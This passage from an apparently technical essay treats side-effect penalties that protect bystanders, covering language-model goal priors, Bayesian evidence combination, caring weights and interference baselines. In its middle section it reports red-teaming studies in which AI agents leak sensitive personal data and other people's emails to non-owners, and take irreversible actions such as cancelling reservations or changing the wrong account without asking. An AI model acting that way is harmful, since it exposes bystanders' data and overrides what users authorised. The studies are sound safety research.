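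Newer models don't always use evidence well either. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of candidate goals, about 14 on average, and part of a sequence of actions from puzzles such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. A model's answer counted as correct if it ranked the true goal first or tied for first. The researchers compared the models with a symbolic method that counts how many of the steps each goal requires have already happened.

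As the share of actions shown rose from 10% to 100%, the symbolic method's accuracy rose from 45% to 99%. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, rose from 47% to 79%. GPT-4o fell from 44% to 32% when the share rose to 30%, and recovered only to 45% with all actions shown. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B rose from 67% to 97%, though its starting score was easier to reach because it ranked about five goals joint first with 10% of the actions.

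A model like GPT-4o is a poor choice for recognising an unusual person. If its answers depend on what is typical and hardly change with the evidence, it will still describe a typical visitor after somebody has used the step-free door a hundred times. Applying Bayes' rule explicitly raises the probability of the wheelchair goal with each of those visits, provided that people with that goal are more likely to use the door than people with other goals.

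An explicit formula also lets a designer find which number caused a bad result. If the robot blocks the door, the designer can check whether the prior was too low or the likelihoods were wrong, and change one without affecting the other.

### Goals that never make the list

In Gelpí and colleagues' most open-ended test, Carol has to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's surprise party. She has watched Alice choose four lunches. Alice ate Thai food once, and on the other days she had little choice or was ill. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37% to the two hypotheses that named Thai and Indian food, which were among Alice's real favourites. When asked directly, the language model gave those two less than 5%, and gave 62% to comfort food, cheap food and simple home cooking.

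LAIP's inference was good, but its list of hypotheses had gaps. The 20 hypotheses included eight national or regional cuisines, vegetarianism, a sweet tooth and a love of breakfast food. None mentioned an allergy or a religious dietary rule. If Alice had a peanut allergy, LAIP would never infer it, however long Carol watched her eat, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between the hypotheses on the list.

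The list also had separate entries for "comfort food" and "simple, home-cooked meals", so a uniform prior would give this kind of food extra weight, just as it would give the birdhouse extra weight if a designer listed it three times.

The last hypothesis on the list was that Alice's favourite cuisine was something completely unexpected, and its final probability was 5.7%. Such an entry shows that the list may be incomplete. But a side-effect penalty can't use it in this form, because nobody can calculate how much a robot's action would harm an unspecified goal.

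One way to fill gaps is to keep proposing goals as evidence comes in. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues studied this in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), using a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and observers guess the word. Their algorithm completes partial words to get new guesses, then checks whether the moves so far make sense for each one. For example, if the player has built "ink", it may propose "pink". If the player then puts a "t" on the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because a player who wanted to spell it wouldn't have covered the "p".

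Each new guess g gets the weight

P(g) · P(actions | g) / Q(g)

where Q(g) is the probability that the proposal method would suggest g. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' full formula also includes the player's plans.) Their proposals came from a simple model of letter sequences, but a language model could do the same job.

Dividing by Q(g) matters for bystanders because it makes the inferred probability of each goal depend only on the prior and the person's actions. Texts about workshops probably mention birdhouses more often than step-free doors, so a language model may propose the birdhouse ten times as often. Without the division, the algorithm would treat this as evidence that the user wants the birdhouse.

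The correction can't recover a goal that is missing from the list of proposals, though. If the step-free door appears in 1% of the model's proposals, a list of 20 independent proposals will omit it 82% of the time. Even at 5%, the list will omit it 36% of the time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their algorithm's guesses with those of 100 people. The overlap was 0.33 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every word the blocks could spell. The match was closest when the algorithm kept only two guesses at a time. People apparently consider few possibilities, which is efficient but a bad model for a side-effect penalty, because a system that copies them will drop unlikely goals early, and the people who hold those goals most need the system to keep track of them.

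Some systems infer new goals from conversation. GOOD, a baseline in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), prompts a language model to simulate the user under each candidate goal. It compares the results with what the user wrote, updates each goal's probability, and adds or removes goals as the conversation continues. This suits an operator, who can mention an allergy when it becomes relevant, but a bystander usually isn't part of the conversation.

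*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies a similar idea to actions. A robot and a person build something together, and each sees the target from a different side. A language model predicts what the person would do for each target they might have in mind, and a second prompt compares these predictions with what the person did. The method avoids calculating a full plan for each target, but it starts from a fixed list of targets.

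Candidate goals are more useful to a side-effect penalty if a computer can check whether a person can still achieve them. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) gives a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, one to three demonstrations of a task. The model writes short programs that could describe the demonstrator's intention, such as putting the utensils upright in a pot, in order of size. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the demonstrator had that intention, and the model uses the scores to write better programs.

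Compared with methods that lacked this check, the robot's success rate in new layouts was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration and 28 points higher after three.

ROTE, the program-writing system described earlier, predicts people's routines but can't estimate how much an interruption would harm them. Zandonati and colleagues' programs specify goals and constraints, so a planner could test whether a workshop user can still finish the job after the robot has stacked its crates. However, their system produces only one best explanation, and it learns from people deliberately showing a robot what to do.

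### Finding out what a model assumes

Most of these results provide little evidence about whether a language model can supply the prior. LAIP's main restaurant results and LIRAS use uniform priors, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based theirs on word frequencies. Yet the prior determines whether a goal reaches its protection threshold when there is no other evidence.

The prior a language model gives when asked directly for a number may differ from the prior that fits its other answers. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes how to check for this by fitting a statistical model to the language model's predictions, working out which prior would explain them, and comparing that prior with the stated one.

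Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, recover a prior without asking for it. They borrowed the method from psychologists, who use it on people. For example, to find out what GPT-4 assumes about how long men live, they

1. gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live
2. picked a new age at random between 1 and the answer
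3. asked again about a man of that age, and so on for 12 rounds.

If the model draws each answer at random from its posterior, the distribution of answers eventually matches its prior, regardless of the age the chain started with. The procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the sampling technique that Shah and colleagues tried for RLSP.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains for each of several topics, including coin flips, the strength of causes and the baking times of cakes. GPT-4's priors looked similar to people's. Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether the recovered priors could predict GPT-4's other judgements about causes. For causes that produce an effect, the typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a uniform prior. For causes that prevent an effect, it was 0.27, slightly worse than the uniform prior's 0.26.

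A designer could try the same with goals. They would show the model an evening's behaviour in the workshop, ask what the visitor wanted, simulate another evening for somebody with that goal, and ask again. After many rounds, the share of answers that give the step-free door as the goal would be an estimate of the model's prior for that goal.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) found a flaw in this method. In the coin-flip test, GPT-4's answers had drifted towards all heads or all tails, as if it expected every coin to be completely biased. Cui and Yu point out that this could happen without any such belief. Suppose a model always predicts the same proportion of heads that it just saw, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in the next 100. The next round then uses a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, which might give 8 heads or 6. The number of heads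 keeps changing between rounds until it reaches 0 or 10, and then it stays there. If the chain started with 7 heads, it ends at all heads with probability 0.7.

Cui and Yu suggest starting the chain from different values, because results that depend on the starting value don't reveal a prior. GPT-4o mini failed this check on coin flips, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1-70B passed. All the models passed on life expectancy. Cui and Yu didn't test GPT-4 itself, so it's unclear whether its apparent belief in biased coins is real.

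If a designer estimates a prior from a language model's answers, and the model always gives its most probable answer, the estimate could leave out a minority altogether. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to visitors who use the steps and 0.1 to those who need the step-free door. The designer gives it a description of somebody sweeping the floor, which is no evidence either way. Sampled answers would name the step-free door 10% of the time, but the most probable answer never would, so the designer would wrongly conclude that the prior for the step-free door is zero.

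A prior that accurately describes the model's assumptions may still be wrong about people. A designer can test its calibration by collecting many cases in which the model gave a goal a 5% probability and checking whether about 5% of the people had that goal. Rare goals are the hardest to check because a short record, such as the 20 recorded visits to the workshop, may contain no examples of them.

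A designer should also ask the question in several ways, because two findings suggest that wording and format matter. GPT-4o's agreement with the exact model fell from 0.94 to 0.22 when Gelpí and colleagues asked for the answer directly instead of going through LAIP's steps, and Gusmão and colleagues found that a goal's position in the list could affect a model's answer. But when Zhu and Griffiths repeated one of their tests about causes with four different cover stories, GPT-4's priors still resembled people's. If the estimate for the step-free door varies from 0.01 to 0.08 with the wording, the door's protection depends on which wording the designer happened to use.

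### Whose goals a model suggests

A language model's suggestions depend on whose writing and judgements went into its training. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe how paid annotators' rankings of a model's answers become the "human preferences" that guide its training. Project managers and clients often decide which values the annotators should apply. The people whose online writing makes up most of the training text usually don't know that developers have used it.

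Later training doesn't necessarily remove a model's initial biases. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Christian and colleagues (2026) about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models built on different base models kept different biases in their values, even after identical fine-tuning. So if two language models share a base and both fail to mention wheelchair users, the second omission adds little evidence to the first.

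Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which could become entrenched and harm marginalised groups. Even a stereotype that sounds considerate can distort a penalty. If a model suggests that wheelchair users come to the workshop to be helped, the robot may keep a chair free for a helper and put the lathe out of the wheelchair users' reach.

A designer could also ask a language model to play 100 different visitors and count their goals. This works only if the simulated visitors vary as much as real ones. Cui and Yu's results give reason to doubt that they would. GPT-4o mini behaved almost as if it always gave the same answer to the same coin-flip question, even at a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

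Lower temperatures reduce variety by design. At 0.5, the system squares the probability of each possible next word and rescales the results. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 to "steps" and 0.1 to "ramp", the probability of "ramp" falls to about 0.012. A designer who counted the answers would put the need for step-free access well below the threshold of 0.05, although the model originally gave it a probability of 0.1.

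Training on simulated visitors could make this worse. Zhu and Griffiths mention earlier research on "model collapse", in which models that learn from other models' output gradually forget improbable events. A system that learned about visitors this way could forget their rare goals first.

Designers can avoid some omissions by asking about particular groups, though they have to think of the groups themselves. If they ask what a wheelchair user would need in the workshop, the model is very unlikely to omit the door. But its answer won't include how many such visitors to expect, so designers would have to get the probability from another source, such as the membership list.

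### Naming people and protecting them

Listing everyone a system might harm doesn't ensure that the system avoids harming them. Ziems and colleagues use the term "indirect stakeholders" for people who don't use a language model but are affected by it. If a doctor uses one to write clinical notes, the indirect stakeholders include the patient, relatives, insurers and hospital administrators. Ziems and colleagues say there is no formula for deciding whom to put first, but they suggest considering who is badly represented in design decisions and who is most likely to be harmed.

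Shapira and colleagues studied how AI agents treat bystanders in practice. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail in a live test environment. The agents had email accounts and could store files and run commands. Each had an owner, but other people could also write to it. In one case, an agent refused a direct request for a sensitive personal detail, then disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email. In another, an agent gave someone other than its owner the contents of emails from unrelated people. Those senders were bystanders because they had given the agent no task and took no part in the exchange.

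According to Shapira and colleagues, these agents lack a "stakeholder model", a consistent representation of whom they serve, who else may be affected and what they owe to each. The agents tended to satisfy whoever wrote most urgently, most recently or most forcefully, and an absent bystander doesn't write to them at all. The study was designed to show that such failures can happen and doesn't estimate how often they do.

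Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, measured a more specific failure, in which an agent acts on an ambiguous request without asking the user to clarify. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations match the name. The agent can't undo a cancellation, so it should ask which one the user means. The researchers ran 16 such tasks and varied what the agent's search returned. The table shows how often 36 earlier agents went ahead without asking.

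| What the search returned | Share of runs in which the agents acted |
|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% |
| One of two matches, and a count of two | 54% |
| Both matches | 20% |

When the search gave a count, the agents had the information they needed. Most agents could report the count when the researchers asked separately, but most of those agents still acted in at least a quarter of the runs. Telling agents to do only what the user's words authorised cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though it also made them act less often when there was only one record.

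The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, looked up the second record whenever they saw a count, and then never acted without asking. But when the search gave no sign of a second record, they went ahead in at least 93% of runs, so greater care doesn't help if the agent has no way of knowing that somebody else exists.

Zhao and colleagues also added a bystander to an existing test of customer-service agents: a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the database lookup returned the bystander first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in 23% to 26% of conversations and revealed some of the bystander's data in about 92%. When it returned the right customer first, they did neither. Two of the newest models also changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

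Showing the agents both accounts reduced wrong changes, but the agents still revealed the other customer's data in 30% to 39% of conversations. The best solution was a lookup that required a street address before returning any account, so nobody had to guess what the other customer wanted. If users knew their address and gave it truthfully, no agent could change or reveal the other account, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did with only one customer.

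A side-effect penalty could give an agent a reason to act on what it knows. If two reservations match a request equally well, cancelling either one is a mistake with probability 0.5. With the workshop's penalty weight of 10 and a loss of 1, the expected penalty is 5, so the agent should ask which one to cancel unless asking would reduce its reward by more than 5.

None of the studies described here puts a language model's goal prior into such a penalty and measures whom the resulting behaviour harms. A direct test would include bystanders with rare goals and compare the language model's prior with a uniform prior and with the true goal frequencies. Measuring how accurately the model guesses people's goals is not enough, because a model that never mentions the step-free door will guess correctly for nearly every visitor to the workshop, even though the robot will still block that door.

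## Combining the evidence and putting it into the penalty

The state of a room, recordings of behaviour and a language model can all supply evidence about the same person's goals, but the penalty needs a single probability for each goal. Bayes' rule provides one, in the following steps:

1. List the people the system may affect and the candidate goals of each.
2. Give each goal a starting probability, so that each person's goals add up to 1. The numbers may come from a language model, a membership list or a uniform prior.
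3. Multiply each starting probability by the likelihood of the observed state if the person had that goal.
4. Multiply the result by the likelihood of the recorded behaviour.
5. Normalise, which means dividing each product by the sum of that person's products so that they add up to 1 again.
6. For each plan the system is considering, work out how much value each goal would lose.
7. Multiply each loss by the goal's probability and by a weight for that person, then add everything up.

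For person i, this gives

Pᵢ(g | state, record) ∝ Pᵢ(g) · P(state | g) · P(record | g)

penalty = Σᵢ αᵢ · Σ Pᵢ(g | state, record) · loss(g)

Each person has their own weight αᵢ, a caring coefficient like those Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use. These weights replace the single penalty weight β. Each person also has their own probabilities, so evidence that one of them wants the birdhouse doesn't make it less likely that another needs the step-free door.

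The workshop example has one regular user and a weight of 10. A language model gives the birdhouse goal a starting probability of 0.02 and the step-free door 0.08. The birdhouse has survived three evenings of work at the bench, and a camera filmed the user clamping its joint on the third. The likelihoods used earlier (0.95 or 0.5 for each evening it survived, 0.88 or 0.12 for the clamping) give the following result.

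| Candidate goal | Starting probability | Likelihood of the state | Likelihood of the record | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the birdhouse | 0.02 | 0.857 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Enter by the step-free door | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The other 98 goals together | 0.90 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

The penalty for throwing out the birdhouse is now 5.1, more than the 2 the robot loses by sparing it, so the robot spares it. The penalty for blocking the door is 0.4, less than the 0.5 the robot loses by keeping it clear, so the robot blocks it. With the starting probabilities alone, the robot would have thrown out the birdhouse and kept the door clear.

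### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct, as Jeon and colleagues note, if the observations are independent of each other once the goal is known. These observations aren't independent, because the camera filmed one of the three evenings that the birdhouse survived. If the user was clamping the joint that evening, the birdhouse was bound to survive it, so multiplying the likelihoods counts the same evening twice.

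The general rule is

P(state, record | g) = P(record | g) · P(state | record, g)

The last term is the likelihood of the state given the record. Only the two unfilmed evenings count towards it, so the likelihoods become 0.95² and 0.5². The probability of the birdhouse goal falls to 0.35 and that of the door goal rises to 0.053, so the robot now protects both.

Overlap between pieces of evidence is often harder to see. If a designer shows a language model the camera footage before asking for starting probabilities, the footage gets counted twice, once in those probabilities and again in step 4. It's safer to ask for the probabilities before showing the footage. A person's choices can also depend on one another. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) distinguishes a person who gives each demonstration separately from one who chooses several as a set. For the second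 person, the inference model has to compare the whole set with every other set they could have given, rather than score each demonstration separately.

When nobody can work out the overlap, a designer can raise a likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1 before multiplying:

Pᵢ(g) · P(state | g)ʷ · P(record | g)

*Bayesian fractional posteriors* (2016) calls the result of such an update a fractional posterior. The evidence counts in full at w = 1 and not at all at w = 0. If two sources are exact copies, raising the likelihood from each to the power 0.5 counts their evidence once. In the workshop, dropping one evening of three is the same as raising the likelihood of the state to the power 2/3.

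Statisticians mostly use these powers for a different problem, a model that is slightly wrong, but the effect on the arithmetic is the same. *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023), which applies the method to economic forecasting, describes a small power as a large cut in the sample size. It also warns that a small power leaves too much uncertainty if the model was roughly right. The workshop robot protects both the birdhouse and the door at any power from about 0.27 to 0.75. It throws out the birdhouse at lower powers and blocks the door at higher ones.

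A fixed power slows a mistaken inference but doesn't stop it, because enough evenings of evidence will still push a goal's probability towards zero. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) uses a power that shrinks as the data grow. With a power of 3/(3 + n), for example, n evenings never count for more than three.

### Sources that contradict each other

Multiplication can also fail when the sources disagree. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Her words, her choices or both are strong evidence for the wrong preference, but we can't tell which, because she may be trying to impress her friends or may want to eat better but give in to temptation.

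Suppose that what Alice says has a likelihood of 0.9 if she wants toast, 0.001 if she wants cake and 0.05 if she wants pasta. For what she does, the likelihoods for toast and cake are swapped, and pasta's is still 0.05. If all three goals start out equally likely, multiplying the two likelihoods for each goal and normalizing gives pasta a probability of 0.58, although pasta is unlikely given either her words or her actions alone.

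Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer to fall back on a broader distribution over rewards. Their main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates a mixture of the behaviours that the two inferred rewards would produce, then fits a reward to that mixture. They prove that following any reward in the resulting distribution is no worse, judged by Alice's true reward, than following the worse of the two inferred rewards. A simpler method takes each feature's weight from one inferred reward or the other and treats every combination as equally likely.

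They tested these methods in a simulated kitchen, using a penalty much like the losses-only formula, except that it measures losses against doing nothing. The kitchen had a limited supply of flour, which the agent could make into pasta or into dough for cake or toast. One source strongly favoured cake and the other toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. The method that mixes individual weights left the flour alone, because one of its combinations values neither cake nor toast. MIRD made the dough, since neither source would have led to pasta.

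Which result is better depends on the purpose. A cook who trusts the sources wants the dough made. The simpler method is safer for a bystander who wanted pasta all along. Krasheninnikov and colleagues agree that this method works well when the only aim is to keep options open.

In another test, one source was RLSP, which inferred a small liking for cakes from a cake already in the kitchen. A hand-written reward also favoured cake, and with six of the seven methods tested, the agent baked another. This test applies the procedure above to one kitchen and one person's preferences. *MAVRL* (2026) works on a larger scale and learns from several types of feedback at once, each with its own likelihood, so nobody has to balance them by hand. It reports better reward recovery on a range of benchmarks, but those benchmarks test reward learning, not bystander protection.

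### The requested change and the status quo

The penalty also has to coexist with the task. In their tests of RLSP, Shah and colleagues added the reward inferred from the room, θ_Alice, to the task reward, θ_task:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_task

Here λ sets the weight of the task reward. The two rewards tend to conflict because the inferred reward usually favours the room as it is, while a task usually requires changing something.

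Shah and colleagues also tried using the task reward as the centre of RLSP's prior. This assumes that Alice's past preferences probably resembled her present request. She has already arranged the room to suit herself, though, so she is probably asking for something new. The method looks more principled than simple addition, but the two performed about equally well in their tests, with some evidence that addition was more robust.

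They propose a better solution, which they leave for future work. The inferred reward mixes up what Alice was doing, such as walking to the black door, with the conditions she wanted to keep while doing it, such as not breaking vases. The robot needs only the conditions:

θ_final = θ_conditions + λ · θ_task

Shah and colleagues suggest separating conditions from tasks by modelling Alice as someone who pursues several subgoals, or the room as the work of several people with different goals. The conditions are whatever stays the same across the subgoals or people, and the tasks are whatever varies.

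This method could work badly for a bystander with an unusual need. If one workshop user in ten needs the space by the door kept clear, the method may classify that need as one person's task and discard it, because it varies between people. Comparing each person's subgoals separately would be safer, since a wheelchair user needs that space clear whatever task they have come to do.

A penalty that counts only losses avoids part of the conflict, because it gives the robot no reason to continue whatever Alice was doing. It doesn't resolve the conflict when the operator asks the robot to clear the bench and somebody's birdhouse is on it.

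### Weighing one person against another

Adding up losses across people requires a common scale, and behaviour doesn't provide one. Multiplying every reward in a person's reward function by ten wouldn't change their best course of action. The caring coefficients have to make up for the missing scale, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use a garden example to show how much depends on them.

Three agents want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 for every step. The shortest path crosses a garden. Its owner, whom Alamdari and colleagues call Alice in their later version, loses 20 if anyone walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and a third agent, Bob, a weight of 1. Its behaviour depends on the weight it gives Alice:

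| Weight on Alice | What the acting agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Walks through the garden |
| 1 | Takes a longer path around it |
| 10 | Builds a fence at a cost of 50, so that Bob has to go around too |

At a weight of 1, keeping Bob out is worth 20 to the acting agent, which isn't enough to justify the fence. At a weight of 10, it is worth 200. The fence becomes worthwhile only at some weight above 2.5, because its benefit must also make up for Bob's extra steps. Bob is a bystander too, and at the highest weight he has to take those extra steps so that Alice is protected.

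The result would be the same if Alice had a weight of 1 and lost 200. A robot that overestimates her distress by a factor of ten therefore behaves like one that cares about her ten times as much. Designers have to adopt some convention for scaling people's losses, and they could rescale each person's value function so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. Under that convention, however, a user who can't get into the workshop may lose no more than one who can't have the radio on, if the radio is all the second user cares about.

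Alamdari and colleagues mention other ways to combine people's values. The agent could maximise the expected value of whoever would be worst off, or give more weight to people who can expect less. Both still require comparing how well off people are. They also suggest voting to choose a value function for each group. Voting can use each person's ranking of the outcomes, which needs no common scale. However, nine people who come up the steps can outvote the one who doesn't.

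### Interference

Even with perfect probabilities and fair weights, the penalty can give a system a reason to interfere with what people are doing. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person eating a meal. Once the food is gone, nobody can complete a future task that involves it, so a system rewarded for keeping future tasks achievable has an incentive to take the food away.

The losses-only formula has the same fault if it compares the outcome with the starting state. Suppose a workshop user is about to build a shelf from the last plank, and three others would each like the plank with probability 0.5. If the robot hides the plank, the first user loses 1, for a penalty of 10. If the robot does nothing, the plank is gone and each of the others has an expected loss of 0.5, for a total penalty of 15. The robot therefore hides the plank, even if all its estimates are correct, because the formula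 penalizes it for something the user did.

Krakovna and colleagues define interference as departing from a default course of action, such as doing nothing, for any purpose other than the task. To test for it, they set the task reward to zero. If any behaviour then earns more than the default, the system has an incentive to interfere.

To remove this incentive, they compare the outcome with a baseline, the state the world would have reached by the same moment if the system had followed the default from the beginning. In a deterministic environment, where the same actions always have the same results, the auxiliary reward for each goal becomes

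min(V(s), V(b))

where s is the actual state and b the baseline state. If the user would have eaten the food anyway, V(b) is zero for every goal that needs it, and saving the food earns nothing. The minimum can never exceed V(b), and a system that follows the default gets V(b) for every goal. So without a task, no other behaviour can do better. In the workshop, the plank is gone in the baseline too. Leaving it alone now costs nothing, and hiding it still costs 10.

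A test of the baseline used a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. An agent with exactly computed rewards took the dish off the belt in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. When a neural network approximated the rewards, adding the baseline reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05. In the other environments, the agent caused equally few side effects with or without the baseline.

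The starting point of the comparison matters too. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. If the baseline starts afresh at every step, then once the door is open the vase breaks by default, so the robot has no reason to close the door. A baseline that runs from the beginning gives it a reason, but may also reward a robot for undoing its own work. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt could collect its reward and then put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues suggest preventing this with a task reward that rewards the vase being safe rather than the act of moving it.

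Krakovna and colleagues' proof doesn't cover environments with chance events. In their example, a person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The robot shouldn't stop the person when they are about to knock it over, and shouldn't break the vase itself when they aren't. Averaging over both possibilities gives the intact vase a baseline value of 0.9, so whenever the person is about to knock it over, the robot can gain up to 0.9 by stepping in. To avoid this, the robot would have to know what was going to happen on that particular occasion, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to provide that information outside a simulation.

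A baseline also removes the penalty for harm that would have happened anyway. If somebody else's timber already blocks the step-free door, V(b) is zero for the person who needs that door, and the robot can add its crates without penalty.

### Mistaking the robot's own changes for people's choices

RLSP assumes that people, not the robot, produced the state it learns from. Shah and colleagues' robots learn from the room as it was before they first acted, so the assumption holds. A robot that works in the same room every night and keeps updating its estimates will soon be learning from a room it has partly arranged itself.

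Suppose the workshop robot has given the door goal a probability of 0.04, as in the table above, and has stacked its crates in front of the door. The next night it finds the space blocked. It assumed earlier that a wheelchair user would leave the space blocked on 1% of evenings, and anyone else on 20%. If it mistakenly assumes that the user, who has done nothing, put the crates there, the probability of the door goal falls to about 0.002, and after another night to about 0.0001. The weight needed to make the robot clear the door rises from 12.5 to 240 and then to 4,800.

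The robot can fix this by logging its actions, including what it moved, when and from where. If the log shows that the robot put the crates by the door, their being there has a likelihood of 1 under every goal, so it doesn't change the probabilities. The log also lets the robot learn from people's reactions. If somebody has pushed the crates aside, that is strong evidence that they wanted the space clear. If the crates are still there, that is weaker evidence than it looks that nobody minds them, because a wheelchair user who couldn't get in couldn't move them either.

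A log of direct actions can miss indirect effects. If the crates stand where users normally keep timber, users may pile it somewhere else, and the robot may wrongly conclude that they prefer it there. To correct for this, the robot has to estimate what people would have done without the crates, which requires a model of how they respond to obstacles.

The baseline also depends on the log. If the robot resets its baseline every night to the room as it finds it, a door it blocked with crates yesterday is already blocked in that baseline, so leaving the crates there incurs no penalty. With a record of its earlier actions, it can compare the room with how it would be if the robot had never brought in the crates.

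## Protecting people whose goals the prior did not expect

The penalty is a sum over candidate goals, weighted by probability. An unlisted goal therefore adds nothing, however badly the robot harms the person who has it. A listed goal below its protection threshold adds a little, but too little by itself to change what the robot does. In either case, a wheelchair user can find the step-free door blocked.

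A designer trying to repair the prior needs to know whether it gives a goal low probability or leaves it out. More evidence can raise the probability of a listed goal, and several improbable listed goals that need the same thing can together outweigh what the agent loses by sparing it, but neither helps a goal that isn't on the list.

If the prior omits a person's goal, an agent using Bayes' rule will attribute their behaviour to some other goal. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) calls a set of models misspecified when the true process lies outside it. An agent with such a set favours whichever model diverges least from the truth, then acts rationally on it. Suppose a wheelchair user comes in by the step-free door on every visit, but the robot's list of goals doesn't include needing step-free access. The closest goal on the list is bringing in timber, which predicts using that door on 40% of visits,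 while every other goal predicts 5%. If the timber goal has a prior probability of 0.01, five visits raise it to 0.997. The robot may then keep the door clear on delivery days and block it on other days.

A goal can also be missing because the person doesn't have it yet. The workshop's regular user may climb the steps today and break a leg in March. Suppose the chance that they will start to need the step-free door is 0.5% in any month. The robot can ignore this if it will move its crates the next morning. If it builds a fixed rack in front of the door, the probability that the need arises within n months is

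1 − 0.995ⁿ

This passes the door's threshold of 0.05 in the eleventh month. The prior for a lasting change has to cover people's goals for as long as the change lasts, but old rooms and recordings are evidence of what they wanted in the past.

### Whether a uniform prior does better

A defender of learned priors can reply that these people had little protection under a uniform prior either. With that prior, the workshop robot threw out the birdhouse and blocked the door. After six evenings of evidence, the robot kept the birdhouse and lowered the probability of the goal involving the door from 0.01 to 0.0068, but it would have blocked the door at either probability.

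The longer the list of possible goals, the less probability a uniform prior gives each one. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a game in which an AI assistant helps someone build a house without knowing which of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they want. If all the houses were equally likely, none would have a probability close to a protection threshold.

But the reply fails when a harm affects several goals. When six of the hundred goals needed the step-free door, a uniform prior was enough to make the robot keep it clear. After the six evenings of birdhouse evidence, the combined probability of those six goals falls from 0.06 to 0.041. The expected penalty for blocking the door is now 0.41, less than the 0.5 the robot would lose by keeping it clear, so the robot blocks it. The evidence has removed the protection that people who need the door had under the uniform prior, much as knowing where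 Alice started removed it from the far-away vase.

### Reserving part of the probability

A designer can limit this effect by keeping a share ε of the probability for goals the data did not suggest:

P(g) = (1 − ε) · P(g | data) + ε · R(g)

R is a fixed distribution that the designer chooses. The data can't change it.

After the six evenings, the birdhouse has a probability of 0.32 and each other goal has 0.0068. Suppose the designer reserves 30% of the probability to distribute according to R. If R is uniform over the hundred goals, the door gets only a hundredth of the reserved share, so its probability rises only to 0.7 × 0.0068 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.008.

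The designer could instead divide the share equally among categories of need, then equally among the goals within each category. Suppose there are five categories. The "access" category contains only the step-free door, the "unfinished projects" category contains the birdhouse and 23 other goals, and the other three contain 25 goals each. Each category gets 0.06.

| Goal | Protection threshold | Share spread over 100 goals | Share spread over five categories |
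|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the birdhouse | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Enter by the step-free door | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.065 |

With the categories, the robot protects both the door and the birdhouse for any reserved share between about 22% and 39%. A smaller share leaves the door below its threshold, and a larger one takes too much from the birdhouse. Goals in the categories of 25 stay at about 0.007, so the robot can still throw away offcuts. It might not do so if the designer had instead protected the door by raising the penalty weight to 73.

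The result depends on the categories, and choosing them means judging which needs matter. If the designer files the door under "fittings" with 24 other goals, its figure drops back to about 0.007. With ten categories instead of five, the figure reaches only 0.035 even if the door has its own category. A designer could look for categories in data, for instance with Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' method for finding the reward functions of hidden groups, but a group that supplied no data wouldn't get a category.

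The size of the share is also a judgement, but a formula may help. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that helps a person steering it with a joystick. A language model repeatedly proposes goals the person might have. If f₁ of n proposals name a goal that no other proposal names, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next proposal will be new is f₁/n. With 6 such goals among 20 proposals, the estimate is 30%, which a designer could use as the reserved share. However, the estimate only covers goals the language model could still propose, and people may have others.

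Fu and colleagues' system stops accepting proposals once the estimate falls to 5%, and in practice it drops goals proposed only once. Dropping such goals may suit somebody with a joystick, who can correct the robot at any moment, but it would be a bad rule for bystanders. If the step-free door makes up 1% of proposals, requiring two mentions raises its chance of being left out of a list of 20 from 82% to 98%.

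The designer also has to add the share after updating on the evidence. If the designer includes it in the starting probabilities instead, the door's probability starts at 0.067, but the birdhouse evidence lowers it to 0.047 after six evenings and 0.026 after eight.

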